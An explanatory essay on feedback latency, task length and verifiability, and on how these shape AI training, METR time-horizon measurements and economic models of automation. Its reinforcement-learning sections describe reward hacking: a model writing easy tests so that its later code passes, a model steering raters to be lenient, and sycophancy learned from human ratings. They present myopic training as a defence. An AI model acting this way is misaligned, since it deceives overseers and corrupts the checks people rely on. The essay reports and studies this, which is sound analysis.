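# Feedback latency, task length and verifiability as separate properties of work

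## Three properties of a task, and why AI training depends on them

Feedback latency is the time from when work is delivered until the facts that settle its quality exist. It matters in the economics of automation and in the training of artificial intelligence (AI) because people and machines both improve by finding out how their earlier attempts turned out. Writers on both subjects often conflate it with task length, which is the time a skilled person needs to do the task, and verifiability, which is how little effort it takes to judge the result correctly from the facts available now. They do so because long tasks are often hard to check and slow to show their worth, but plenty of work has only one of these three traits.

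### A prescription and a proof

Renewing a prescription is a very short professional task. *Time optimization in primary care* (Leite-Costa, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of one minute and 55 seconds across 100 renewal appointments with eight Portuguese general practitioners. Suppose the drug is a statin, which lowers cholesterol to prevent heart attacks and strokes. *Lipid-lowering therapy for primary prevention of cardiovascular disease*, a review of treatment in older adults, cites a meta-analysis by Yourman and colleagues of eight randomised trials with 65,383 adults who had no known cardiovascular disease. Patients had to take a statin for 2.5 years (confidence interval 1.7 to 3.4) before it prevented one major cardiovascular event per 100 people treated, and only one of the eight trials found a reduction in deaths. Some of the effect may come much later. *Legacy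 effect of statins* describes a follow-up of a Scottish trial that compared five years of pravastatin, a statin, with a placebo in middle-aged men. The follow-up suggested that the treatment still made a difference over a 20-year period.

So a doctor may have to wait years to learn whether those two minutes went well. Even then, one patient's history is weak evidence, since people can have a heart attack on the right drug or avoid one on the wrong drug.

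A formal proof is nearly the reverse. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs as code, and a core program, the kernel, checks each proof against its statement. A proof that passes establishes its statement without anybody having to read it, as *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains. Writing such proofs is slow. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes a Lean proof of about 19,000 lines; contributors to Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, put an expert's pace at roughly 150 to 250 lines a day, which makes the proof several months of work for one person. (Archon, an AI system, wrote it in about 80 hours.)

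Checking a proof takes much less time than writing one, though checking a large proof isn't instant. The Lean code behind *A proof of the sharpness conjectures for all saturated fusion systems* (2026) is 61,849 lines long and takes about 241 minutes of processor time to compile when the underlying libraries are already in place. At the pace just mentioned, an expert would need roughly 250 to 410 working days, a year or more, to write that much.

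The kernel leaves one job to people. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026), whose source release runs to almost two million lines, warns that a kernel can certify a proof of the formal statement but cannot detect that the statement is the wrong mathematical claim. A mathematician has to read the theorem and its definitions and decide whether they mean what they should. This takes expertise and some hours or days, but it can start as soon as the proof is finished, because everything that bears on whether the proof is right exists by then.

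The comparison raises three questions about a task: how long the work takes, how easily somebody can judge the result, and when the facts that settle its quality exist. The prescription is quick to write and slow to show its quality, while the proof is the reverse, but not all work follows this pattern. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives two examples of work that is slower to verify than to propose: fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and somebody can propose a novel diet in a sentence, but testing it on a general population takes years. A fact-checker can start today and will finish sooner with more help, but more help can't reveal this year what a diet does to people over ten years.

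Economists have also merged feedback latency with verifiability. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026; AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) models the cost of verifying a task as the wage multiplied by the feedback latency and divided by a measure of human skill. The model therefore counts a wait of several years as if someone were paid for all of that time.

### Reinforcement learning and reward

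These differences matter for AI because of how developers now train it. In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts at a task and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that receive a higher score, called the reward. The model has usually learned from a large body of text beforehand. Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, call reinforcement learning the method behind recent gains in AI capability. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy writes in *Verifiability* that for a task to suit reinforcement learning, the model must be able to start over, make a great many attempts, and get a reward for each one from an automated process.

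Rewards come from two main sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare the model's answers, and developers often train a second model to predict those ratings so that nobody has to read every attempt. Some developers have an AI system do the rating from the start. In either case, the model picks up the rater's blind spots. A well-known result is sycophancy, where a model learns to tell users what they probably want to hear because people tend to rate that highly.

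The other source is an automatic checker, such as the Lean kernel or a test suite that runs the model's code. The reward does not depend on anyone's opinion of the attempt, so, as Tomei and Klein Teeselink point out, a model's ability is not limited to the level of the best human workers. The standard example is the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A human rater scoring each move as it was played would probably have marked it down. AlphaGo could learn to play it because the rules of Go define winning exactly and games end quickly.

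Any reward can reflect only what is known when the model receives it. This does not limit the reward for a proof, but it severely limits the reward for a statin prescription. A rater can check whether the dose fits the patient's record, whether the drug interacts badly with another and whether the choice follows the guidelines, but not whether the patient will have a heart attack four years later. The rater can therefore judge decision quality, meaning whether the choice was right given what was known, but not outcome quality, meaning how well it turned out.

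If a developer had to wait 2.5 years for the outcome of each round of training before starting the next, they could complete only four rounds in a decade, however many patients took part in each. Developers therefore use judgements that are available sooner, as do the people who evaluate systems already in use.

In a pilot, Utah lets the company Doctronic use AI to automate prescription renewals described as routine and guideline-based in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and the company's reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the system declined to renew, the physicians thought it was overly cautious 31% of the time, and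 one of the company's chief executives said it could tune the system to approve more. Physicians can make these judgements by reading the file, but the judgements could not reflect how the patients would fare over the following years.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the programme, partly because patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated or poor therapy for months or years. This delay arises because nobody checks. A doctor who examined such a patient could often spot the outdated drug that day. More checking would shorten the delay, but it would not shorten the years a statin takes to show its effect.

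### Myopic training

Most tasks that developers now care about involve a series of actions, and ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early action credit for what follows from it. If the model receives rewards r₁, r₂, r₃, …, training pushes it to maximise r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This teaches models to plan ahead, but it can also teach them to arrange their own later rewards. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a model that writes tests for a piece of code and then writes the code. Tests that are correct but far too easy earn the model nothing extra when it writes them, but they raise its reward in the next step, when almost any code will pass. A model that dealt repeatedly with the same human raters might similarly gain from an early action that made them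 more lenient or less attentive later on.

Myopic training removes that incentive. The developer rewards each action on an immediate judgement, never on its later consequences, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to zero. A model trained only on immediate results would often be useless, so Farquhar and colleagues add a second component to the reward, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer may look as far ahead as they like, and may even commission a research project before deciding, but the estimate should not draw on what actually happened after the model acted.

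A model that is never rewarded for the later effects of its actions gains nothing in training from steering its raters over time, because later ratings don't change the reward for the action that influenced them. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that an agent under their scheme has an incentive to control its present state and reward but not later ones. However, the model can still gain by making a bad action look good to the overseer at the time. The scheme also removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning supplies, so a model that picked up long-range aims in some other way could still act on them.

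Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that myopic training, almost by definition, earns less reward than ordinary reinforcement learning. A move like AlphaGo's would be hard or impossible to learn this way, because no overseer would have foreseen its value. They thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of 2025 and advised developers to improve their monitoring first.

The loss across the whole economy would depend on how much work takes a long time to show its quality. When code runs or fails within seconds of the model writing it, an immediate judgement captures most of its quality, so the loss is small. When the results take years, the model can learn only what the overseer was able to foresee. Ordinary reinforcement learning can use late results only if the developer waits for them, so some of the loss comes from the delay itself and would arise under either method.

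### Counting the work

To estimate how much work has a long delay before people can tell how good it is, we need a list of tasks. The usual source is O*NET, a database of American occupations that the US Department of Labor sponsors. It breaks each occupation into tasks, and its *Task Statements* file in release 31.0 contains 18,838 of them. A typical one is "Draft written correspondence", which can describe very different work for a legal secretary and a chief executive.

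Economists use the list to estimate what share of work AI could affect. People, or language models following written instructions, rate each task on whether AI could do it or speed it up. The economists then add up the ratings, usually giving more weight to the tasks that matter most in each job. Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite the best-known result, from a 2024 paper by Eloundou and colleagues, that about 80% of US workers have at least 10% of their tasks exposed to language models. A task counts as exposed if a model, alone or with extra software, could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. This definition doesn't include how long it takes to find out whether quality was maintained.

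Tomei and Klein Teeselink's own index rates how readily AI could learn each task through reinforcement learning. Tasks that need a body score zero. Language models rate the rest from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, and the index is the average, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. One dimension covers both the timing of feedback and how finely it breaks down. Because all eight count equally, work whose quality nobody could know for ten years could still score 87.5 if it got the worst mark on that dimension and the best on the other seven.

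Treating feedback delay as a separate property could reclassify tasks in both directions. Renewing a prescription is short, and a physician can rate it on the spot, so it looks easy for AI to learn, but its effect on the patient may take years to appear. Proving a hard theorem in Lean takes an expert months, yet a model can find out the same day whether it succeeded. If such changes roughly cancel out, the published totals hold and only the list of jobs behind them changes. If they don't, the totals are wrong as well.

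## Task length: what time horizons measure and leave out

Researchers have measured task length far more carefully than feedback latency or verifiability. The best-known measurements come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. Its main measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half of the time, where length is how long the task takes skilled people. Forecasters extrapolate time horizons to predict when AI will take on longer projects, so it matters whether we can infer anything from a long horizon about work whose quality becomes clear only slowly.

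### How METR arrives at a time horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six of them, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a person one to 30 seconds. Another 97 take from one minute to 30 hours, and seven are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each.

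Professionals with an average of about five years' experience then made timed attempts at most of the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow attempt does not distort much. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no such times. Each model attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored every attempt. When the score was graded rather than pass or fail, the researchers counted the attempt as a success if it reached a level typical of the human attempts.

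The last step is to fit a logistic curve for each model, which relates its chance of success, p, to the length of the task, t:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and the fitting procedure chooses the h and β that best match the model's results. When the task length t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and the predicted success rate p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve also gives horizons for other success rates. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, so by that ratio it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 18 to 28 minutes.

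A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a human expert about two hours, though people often misread it as the time a model can work alone. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that AI agents (models with tools that let them act over many steps) are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon also can't necessarily do everything a person does in two hours. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

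The times also come from people new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers to fix issues. A task's measured length therefore depends partly on whom the researchers time.

### The readings and their ceiling

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from then until early 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks. It estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and a horizon of 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. METR corrected an error in its curve fitting about five weeks later, so these figures are approximate.

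METR's time-horizon estimates became less certain as models began to solve the hardest tasks in its suite. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, but METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). If a model solves nearly every task in the suite, its horizon could be any length beyond that of the hardest tasks. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

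METR's newest results appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

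### What the scoring covers

METR chose self-contained tasks for its original suite and scored them all automatically, so success can be determined as soon as the model stops working. One of its eight-hour tasks is to speed up a tool that tests trade executions against past data, aiming for a thirtyfold improvement without changing what the tool does. A program can measure the speed and compare the outputs immediately. The score doesn't depend on whether a trader who relies on the tool makes money, which would take much longer to learn.

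Feedback latency is therefore close to zero across the whole suite, from three-second tasks to 30-hour ones. A long horizon on these tasks is not evidence about how well AI does work whose quality becomes clear only later. METR's researchers acknowledge much of the gap between their tasks and real ones. Witkin's critique of the benchmark, *Against the METR graph*, quotes their list of differences: automatic scoring leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgements, no task involves other agents, and few tasks require careful use of a limited resource or have serious consequences for mistakes.

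Automatic scoring also misses faults that a reviewer could find on the first day. METR reported in March 2026 that maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the recent AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from open-source code. The tests missed problems that the maintainers could see by reading the code, without waiting for new information.

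The November update relies less on automatic scoring. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks depend on judgement, but METR's staff could score the evaluations from their designs, so the results provide little evidence about delayed feedback.

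### Worker ratings of ordinary tasks

METR's tasks cover a small part of the economy. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses a much wider sample from O*NET. The title refers to two ways AI could spread through work. In a crashing wave, success falls steeply with task length, so each better model quickly masters a band of slightly longer tasks. In a rising tide, success barely depends on length, so each better model improves a little on tasks of every length.

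They used GPT-4 to find O*NET tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time, and wrote up to two concrete examples of each task they kept. The final sample had 6,648 tasks and 12,078 examples. Five models from a pool of 41 attempted each example. People with experience of the job gave more than 60,000 ratings, scoring the results from 1 to 9 according to how a hypothetical manager would view them. A 7 means the output is usable without edits and just sufficient, an 8 means it matches an average worker's output, and a 9 means it is better than that.

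Across all models and tasks, 60% of outputs scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. A tenfold increase in task length lowered the chance of scoring at least 7 by only about 6.6 percentage points. The fitted curve gives about 68% for a ten-minute task and 55% for one that takes 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. In roughly half of the occupational groups, Mertens and colleagues could not distinguish the effect of length from zero.

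METR's curves are much steeper than Mertens and colleagues'. If a model's 80% horizon is a quarter to a sixth as long as its 50% horizon, the model should succeed on only 9 to 14% of tasks ten times as long as those it completes half the time. Mertens and colleagues' slope stayed about as flat when they allowed for differences between models, so pooling strong models with weak ones can't be the only reason it is flat.

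The type of work may explain the contrast. A long document can take many hours to write without every part depending on the one before, while a single broken part can stop a program from running. Mertens and colleagues offer a similar mathematical account, in which the slope reflects how many steps depend on one another. The contrast may also arise because readers miss errors in long documents that a test would catch. But human judges can be stricter than tests. METR found that agents' performance on software work dropped substantially when it scored the results as a whole instead of with a program.

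The raters judged each output as delivered. This works well for a routine letter, whose faults are mostly visible in the text. For a treatment plan or advice to a client, a rating of 7 means an experienced worker thought a manager would accept it at the time. The rating cannot reflect how the patient or client would fare afterwards. The raters' experience gives their judgements some value as predictions, but the study has no later outcomes to compare them with. METR's original suite leaves out work with slow outcomes. Mertens and colleagues' sample very probably includes such work, but the raters scored it before the outcomes existed.

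### Whether length can stand in for feedback

Task length can reasonably serve as a general measure of difficulty, including the difficulty caused by poor feedback. Longer tasks offer more chances to fail. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) argues that agents struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps. Feedback also tends to be sparser on long tasks. A bad decision on the first day of a three-month project may not show until the end, when it is hard to tell which of many decisions caused the problem.

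Task length appears to predict AI performance well. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time explained about 83% of the variation in average success rates. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested whether other features of METR's tasks predict AI performance and found almost no significant effects. If long tasks are generally the ones with poor feedback, a forecaster could use the horizon alone and expect AI to reach slow-feedback work as it grows.

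However, researchers can't use METR's original suite to test that inference, because every task in it has a quick verdict, so delay doesn't vary. The same analysis notes that its sample includes only software tasks that a program can grade, and suggests that the expected pattern may be more noticeable elsewhere.

The argument about chances to fail also assumes that mistakes go uncorrected. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. If any mistake ruins the result, the chance of success is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If the model can instead detect a failed step at once and retry it once, and the attempts are independent, both attempts fail only 0.25% of the time, and the chance of success rises to 0.9975¹⁰⁰, or about 78%. Feedback during the work makes the task feasible without changing its length.

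METR describes a typical task of several hours as iterative debugging, in which each fix reveals a new problem. Such work is long but gives feedback at almost every step, and models have become better at using that feedback. Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. Repeating failed actions was the main problem in 12 of the GPT-4 runs and two of the o1 runs. Agents still struggled without clear feedback loops. Models also did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of equal length. The researchers rated messiness using 16 factors, such as whether the environment changes during the work. But performance improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks, which gives some support for extrapolating the trend.

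Formal proof is another long task with frequent feedback, since Lean can check each lemma as the writer completes it. Archon's proof, which would have taken an expert months, shows that AI can already do some work of this length. Similarly, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, cites an argument that computers of the early 1990s would have had a time horizon of hours or days if it were measured on chess. The conversion from chess skill to time is speculative, but nobody would have concluded that those computers could do a day's office work.

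A time horizon does not by itself show which short tasks AI can take over. In 2025, when the best measured horizon was about an hour, Epoch AI asked why AI had not taken over more of the work that people finish in less time, such as writing most emails. It gave three reasons. First, horizons differ greatly between fields. Second, many jobs need more than the 50% reliability used for the one-hour figure. A rough extrapolation of METR's curve to 99% reliability gives a horizon of under a minute, though METR has too little data to measure success rates that high. Third, AI may lack context. When it drafts a reply to a job enquiry, for example, it may not know whether the recipient wants the job or what was said in an earlier conversation.

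The email example mostly shows that task length leaves out context. Feedback need not be delayed in that case, because the recipient could supply the missing facts and judge the draft the same day. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates from company data that models succeed 80% of the time on real internal tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his own upward adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. He puts the METR-style estimates at 33 to 41 times those lengths. Part of the gap arises because the METR-style estimates time people who know the code less well, and unclear requests may add to it, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of delayed feedback.

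The statin prescription is a clearer case. Judged by length, it is among the easiest professional tasks, and a long horizon may well be enough to predict that AI can produce a renewal that physicians accept, as in the Utah pilot. But the horizon doesn't predict whether those renewals prevent heart attacks.

Extrapolating to much longer work has a related problem. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues used a simple projection to estimate that the horizon would reach one month, or 167 working hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. But people on month-long projects usually work with others and hear from a manager along the way, while METR's tasks are self-contained. A one-month horizon could mean the ability to do a month of work with regular feedback or the very different ability to do it with none. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also notes that the acceleration it measured is concentrated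 in programming and mathematics, where automatic checks are easy, and may not extend to other work.

Task length and feedback latency are easy to confuse because both add to the wait between an action and the verdict on it. Task length adds the work that remains after the action, and feedback latency adds the time between delivery and the verdict. On a three-month project with an instant final check, a decision made on the first day may wait three months for its verdict, and all of that wait is task length. A faster worker shortens it. Archon finished its proof in about 80 hours, so even its earliest choices had a verdict within four days. Working faster generally does not shorten the wait after delivery. An AI system that renewed a statin prescription in one second would save the doctor two minutes and leave the 2.5-year wait unchanged.

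## Verifiability: when checking is cheap, and when one can only wait

Developers need a way to score a model's attempts before they can train it by reinforcement learning, so the ease of checking a task strongly affects how well AI learns to do it. Wei calls this the verifier's law. The easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei says the relation is proportional, though he gives no units for either side. He lists five conditions that make a task verifiable:

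1. Everybody agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Somebody can check any one solution within a few seconds.
3. Somebody can check many solutions at the same time.
4. The verdict closely tracks the real quality of the solution, so there is little noise.
5. Solutions to the same problem can be ranked from worse to better.

Wei's explanation is that a neural network learns most when it receives many adjustments, each based on a strong signal. Most benchmarks lack the fifth condition because they only mark answers right or wrong, but a developer can average the marks over many examples to get a finer score. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that guesses solutions, scores them and keeps improving on them. One of its problems was finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side one. A program can measure any proposed arrangement immediately, and Wei expects AI to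 solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years.

Karpathy's shorter list has similar criteria. A task should be resettable (each attempt can start fresh), efficient (a model can make many attempts) and rewardable (attempts can be scored automatically). He draws a parallel with 1980s computing, when the best predictor of whether a machine would take over a job was whether someone could write down the job's rules. He expects models to learn unverifiable tasks only by generalising from other training or by weaker means such as imitating examples.

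Neither list has a separate condition for when the facts needed for a verdict will exist. Wei's requirement that a check take only seconds rules out both slow outcomes and checks that take a lot of work.

### Slow to check for two different reasons

Wei's examples of the essay and the diet show how the effort of checking gets mixed up with the wait for a result. He describes both as harder to verify than to propose, although the essay takes effort to check and the diet takes years to test.

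When there are many attempts to check, the work of checking adds up, but the waits can overlap. Checking a hundred essays takes about a hundred times as much work as checking one. Testing a hundred diets also takes more work than testing one, but researchers can run the trials side by side and have all the results after the same number of years.

Wei points out that research done in advance can make a task easier to verify. With an answer key, marking a competition mathematics problem is trivial, and with good test cases, nobody has to read a program line by line to see whether it works. Preparation sometimes helps only a little. If the task is to name a Dutch football player, a list of famous ones speeds up the marking, but the marker still has to look up anyone who is not on it.

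All these aids depend on facts that somebody can collect beforehand. Nobody can write the answer key for a new diet until people have followed it for long enough. Results from similar diets may give a good prediction, but it could still be wrong.

### A formula that puts a price on waiting

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, builds the wait into a model of which work AI will take over. The model gives every task in the economy a number i between 0 and 1, with higher numbers for tasks that are harder to automate. The cost of having AI do task i is

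c_A(i) = i / K_C

where K_C is the scale of automation, roughly computing power multiplied by the knowledge that AI can reuse. Automation pays when c_A(i) is less than w, the human wage, so it covers all tasks with i below wK_C. As computing power grows, that limit moves up until it includes everything.

The cost of verifying the result is

c_H(i) = w · t_fb(i) / S_nm

Here t_fb(i) is the feedback latency, S_nm is the stock of human experience, meaning skill that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down, and B is the verification budget, the most anybody would pay to have the result verified. A task counts as verifiable when c_H(i) < B, which is equivalent to t_fb(i) < B · S_nm / w. More experience or a bigger budget raises this limit on latency, and a higher wage lowers it.

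The two comparisons divide all work into four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Catalini, Hui and Wu worry most about the Runaway Risk Zone, where firms have a reason to use AI although nobody can afford to verify what it does. They expect this zone to grow because more computing power makes more tasks cheap to automate, and because fewer people gain the experience that keeps verification affordable as AI takes over junior work.

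A statin renewal takes about 2.5 years to show a benefit. The paper gives no units, but if w is $200,000 a year and S_nm is 10, verifying one renewal costs 200,000 × 2.5 / 10, or $50,000. Nobody would pay that, so if AI can write renewals cheaply, they fall into the Runaway Risk Zone. That seems a fair description, since no one can confirm the long-term result when the renewal is written.

The problem is that, under the formula, the renewal can become verifiable without anyone learning sooner whether the drug prevented a heart attack. If wages halve, the cost drops to $25,000, and if experience increases tenfold, it drops to $5,000. If a rich patient offers $60,000, the renewal becomes verifiable without any other change.

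The authors partly answer this. They define t_fb as the time until the "ground truth" of an outcome is known, from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a venture capital investment. They explain that the formula is meant to price responsibility as well as hours of inspection, since an investor who spends an afternoon reviewing a start-up is still responsible for the decision years later. This is reasonable, as insurers also tend to charge more for longer cover. But a doctor can be responsible for thousands of renewals during the same 2.5 years, and the formula charges for the whole period again with each one. A price for risk would also normally depend on the likelihood and severity of the harm, and the formula includes neither.

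They describe latency as the time an error remains undetected, but an error can stay undetected because nobody looked. They also say that experience shortens the effective latency, because an expert can intuit or simulate how a slow task will turn out. An experienced investor may predict well, but still has to wait as many years as a novice to see whether the company succeeds or fails.

Catalini, Hui and Wu separate cost from delay in their text. They distinguish an "economic" blind spot, where verification is possible but costs more than the budget, from a "structural" one, where it is impossible at any budget. Their diagram of the four zones places the structural blind spot at the far end of the Runaway Risk Zone, among the tasks with the longest latency. But their formula has no such region, because for any finite t_fb a large enough budget exceeds the cost. Delay is also only part of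 the structural blind spot, which includes systems too complex for people to understand, and waiting may not make those any clearer.

The paper's practical advice to companies, to shorten t_fb with monitoring, audit trails and records of past failures, has the same ambiguity. A payments company with years of fraud cases, for instance, can recognise a new fraud from its pattern without waiting for the customer to complain. The advice is probably good, because these measures find existing faults earlier and improve predictions about the rest, but they do not change when an outcome occurs.

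The advice to workers is less consistent with the model. It says that jobs with slow feedback are more resistant to immediate automation, and contrasts a venture capitalist, whose bets take about a decade to resolve, with a junior analyst, who gets almost instant feedback on market research. But the formula for automation cost, c_A, doesn't include latency, so slow feedback doesn't make work harder to automate in the model. The paper also warns that slow-feedback work is "dangerously easy to fake". Slow feedback protects the venture capitalist only if clients insist on having a person who is accountable for the result.

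### A test for telling cost from delay

To tell the two obstacles apart, suppose that every relevant expert started work now, with all the money and computers they could use. If they could reach a verdict that no later event would overturn, the obstacle is a lack of resources, but if they could not because something relevant has yet to happen, the obstacle is delay.

The experts may read any record and run any calculation, but a five-year experiment counts as a five-year wait. A confident prediction does not count as a verdict. No amount of effort or time would settle some questions, such as which of two good poems is better, because they fail Wei's first condition, agreement on what a good solution is.

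How easily a piece of work can be checked can depend on which question one asks about it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI-generated solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians had wanted to know for roughly 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. The company published a written proof that it can, together with a version in Lean. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the company's account that its AI agents found the solution in about 88 hours and another model spent 17 more hours writing and checking the Lean version.

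If the Lean statement correctly expresses the problem, the check settles whether the theorem is true, but not whether the written proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, explain that an AI system asked to translate a proof into Lean succeeds when the result compiles, even if it has replaced the argument with another one. They gave a chatbot a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof using the correct factors, so the check passed although the original argument was wrong.

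They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's release. One lemma in the written proof bounds the size of a function's derivatives using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean result needs five more, so it is weaker, and it rests on a somewhat different calculation. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code does not show the written proof to be right, not that the proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen believes that the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

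All 166 pages of the written proof exist, so mathematicians could therefore settle whether it is correct by working through them. This is hard, but waiting would not help. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians say they believe the proof is technically correct but have learned very little from it. Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their result rules out a single procedure that works for every text, but mathematicians may still be able to resolve the ambiguities in a particular one.

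One mathematician told NPR that the proof could advance the field after "some serious re-writing", and another that a deeper understanding of the equations could lead to better models of turbulence. Reading the proof today cannot establish whether either will happen, so judging its usefulness requires waiting.

### Proofs that take years to referee

Checking can take so long that it looks like waiting. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the usual way of stacking oranges. The proof relied on long computer calculations. A panel of twelve referees studied it for several years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all of the calculations. The proof appeared in 2005. In 2014 Hales and a large team completed a formal proof that a computer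 could check.

Nobody had a complete verdict until the end of those 16 years, but the delay was not feedback latency, because everything that determined whether the proof was correct existed in 1998. The referees lacked time and a reliable way to check the calculations, and Hales's team eventually supplied a reliable check by doing more work.

Lack of access can also delay checking. In October 2026, Hindustan Times reports, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of modern physics, has a firm mathematical foundation. The company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists checks whether it is correct. Mathematicians outside the company cannot start checking it until OpenAI publishes the text.

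The effort of checking work matters more as AI produces more of it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts at once, many with Lean proofs, and will add more. To check a manuscript that has no Lean proof, someone has to read the argument or have it translated into Lean.

### A flaw hidden for 25 years, and tomorrow's weather

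Software flaws can also go unnoticed for years even when checking for them requires no wait. In 2014 a developer found that Bash, a program that carries out typed commands on many computers, would run commands that an attacker had hidden in text it was supposed only to store. The flaw, known as Shellshock, had been in the code since 1989. A one-line test with the right input could have revealed it on the first day, but for 25 years nobody thought of trying it, so the time until discovery was noticed delay and not feedback latency.

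An expert in 1989 could have found the Shellshock bug and called it a bad design, but could not yet have established how much damage it would make possible on the web. The bug was so dangerous because many web servers passed text from visitors to Bash, and in 1989 there were no web servers.

Security flaws also show that checking a claim can be much easier than making one. Finding a flaw may mean searching millions of lines of code, while confirming a reported flaw often takes minutes. An AI system that searches code efficiently reduces the work of finding flaws. But a search that finds nothing does not prove that the code is safe, so it remains hard to determine whether a program has any flaws.

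A weather forecast, by contrast, is easy to check, but only after the day it covers. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain in Lisbon tomorrow. One common way to score this is to square the difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. If it rains, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and if it stays dry, it is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, where lower is better. The check takes only a rain gauge and a short program.

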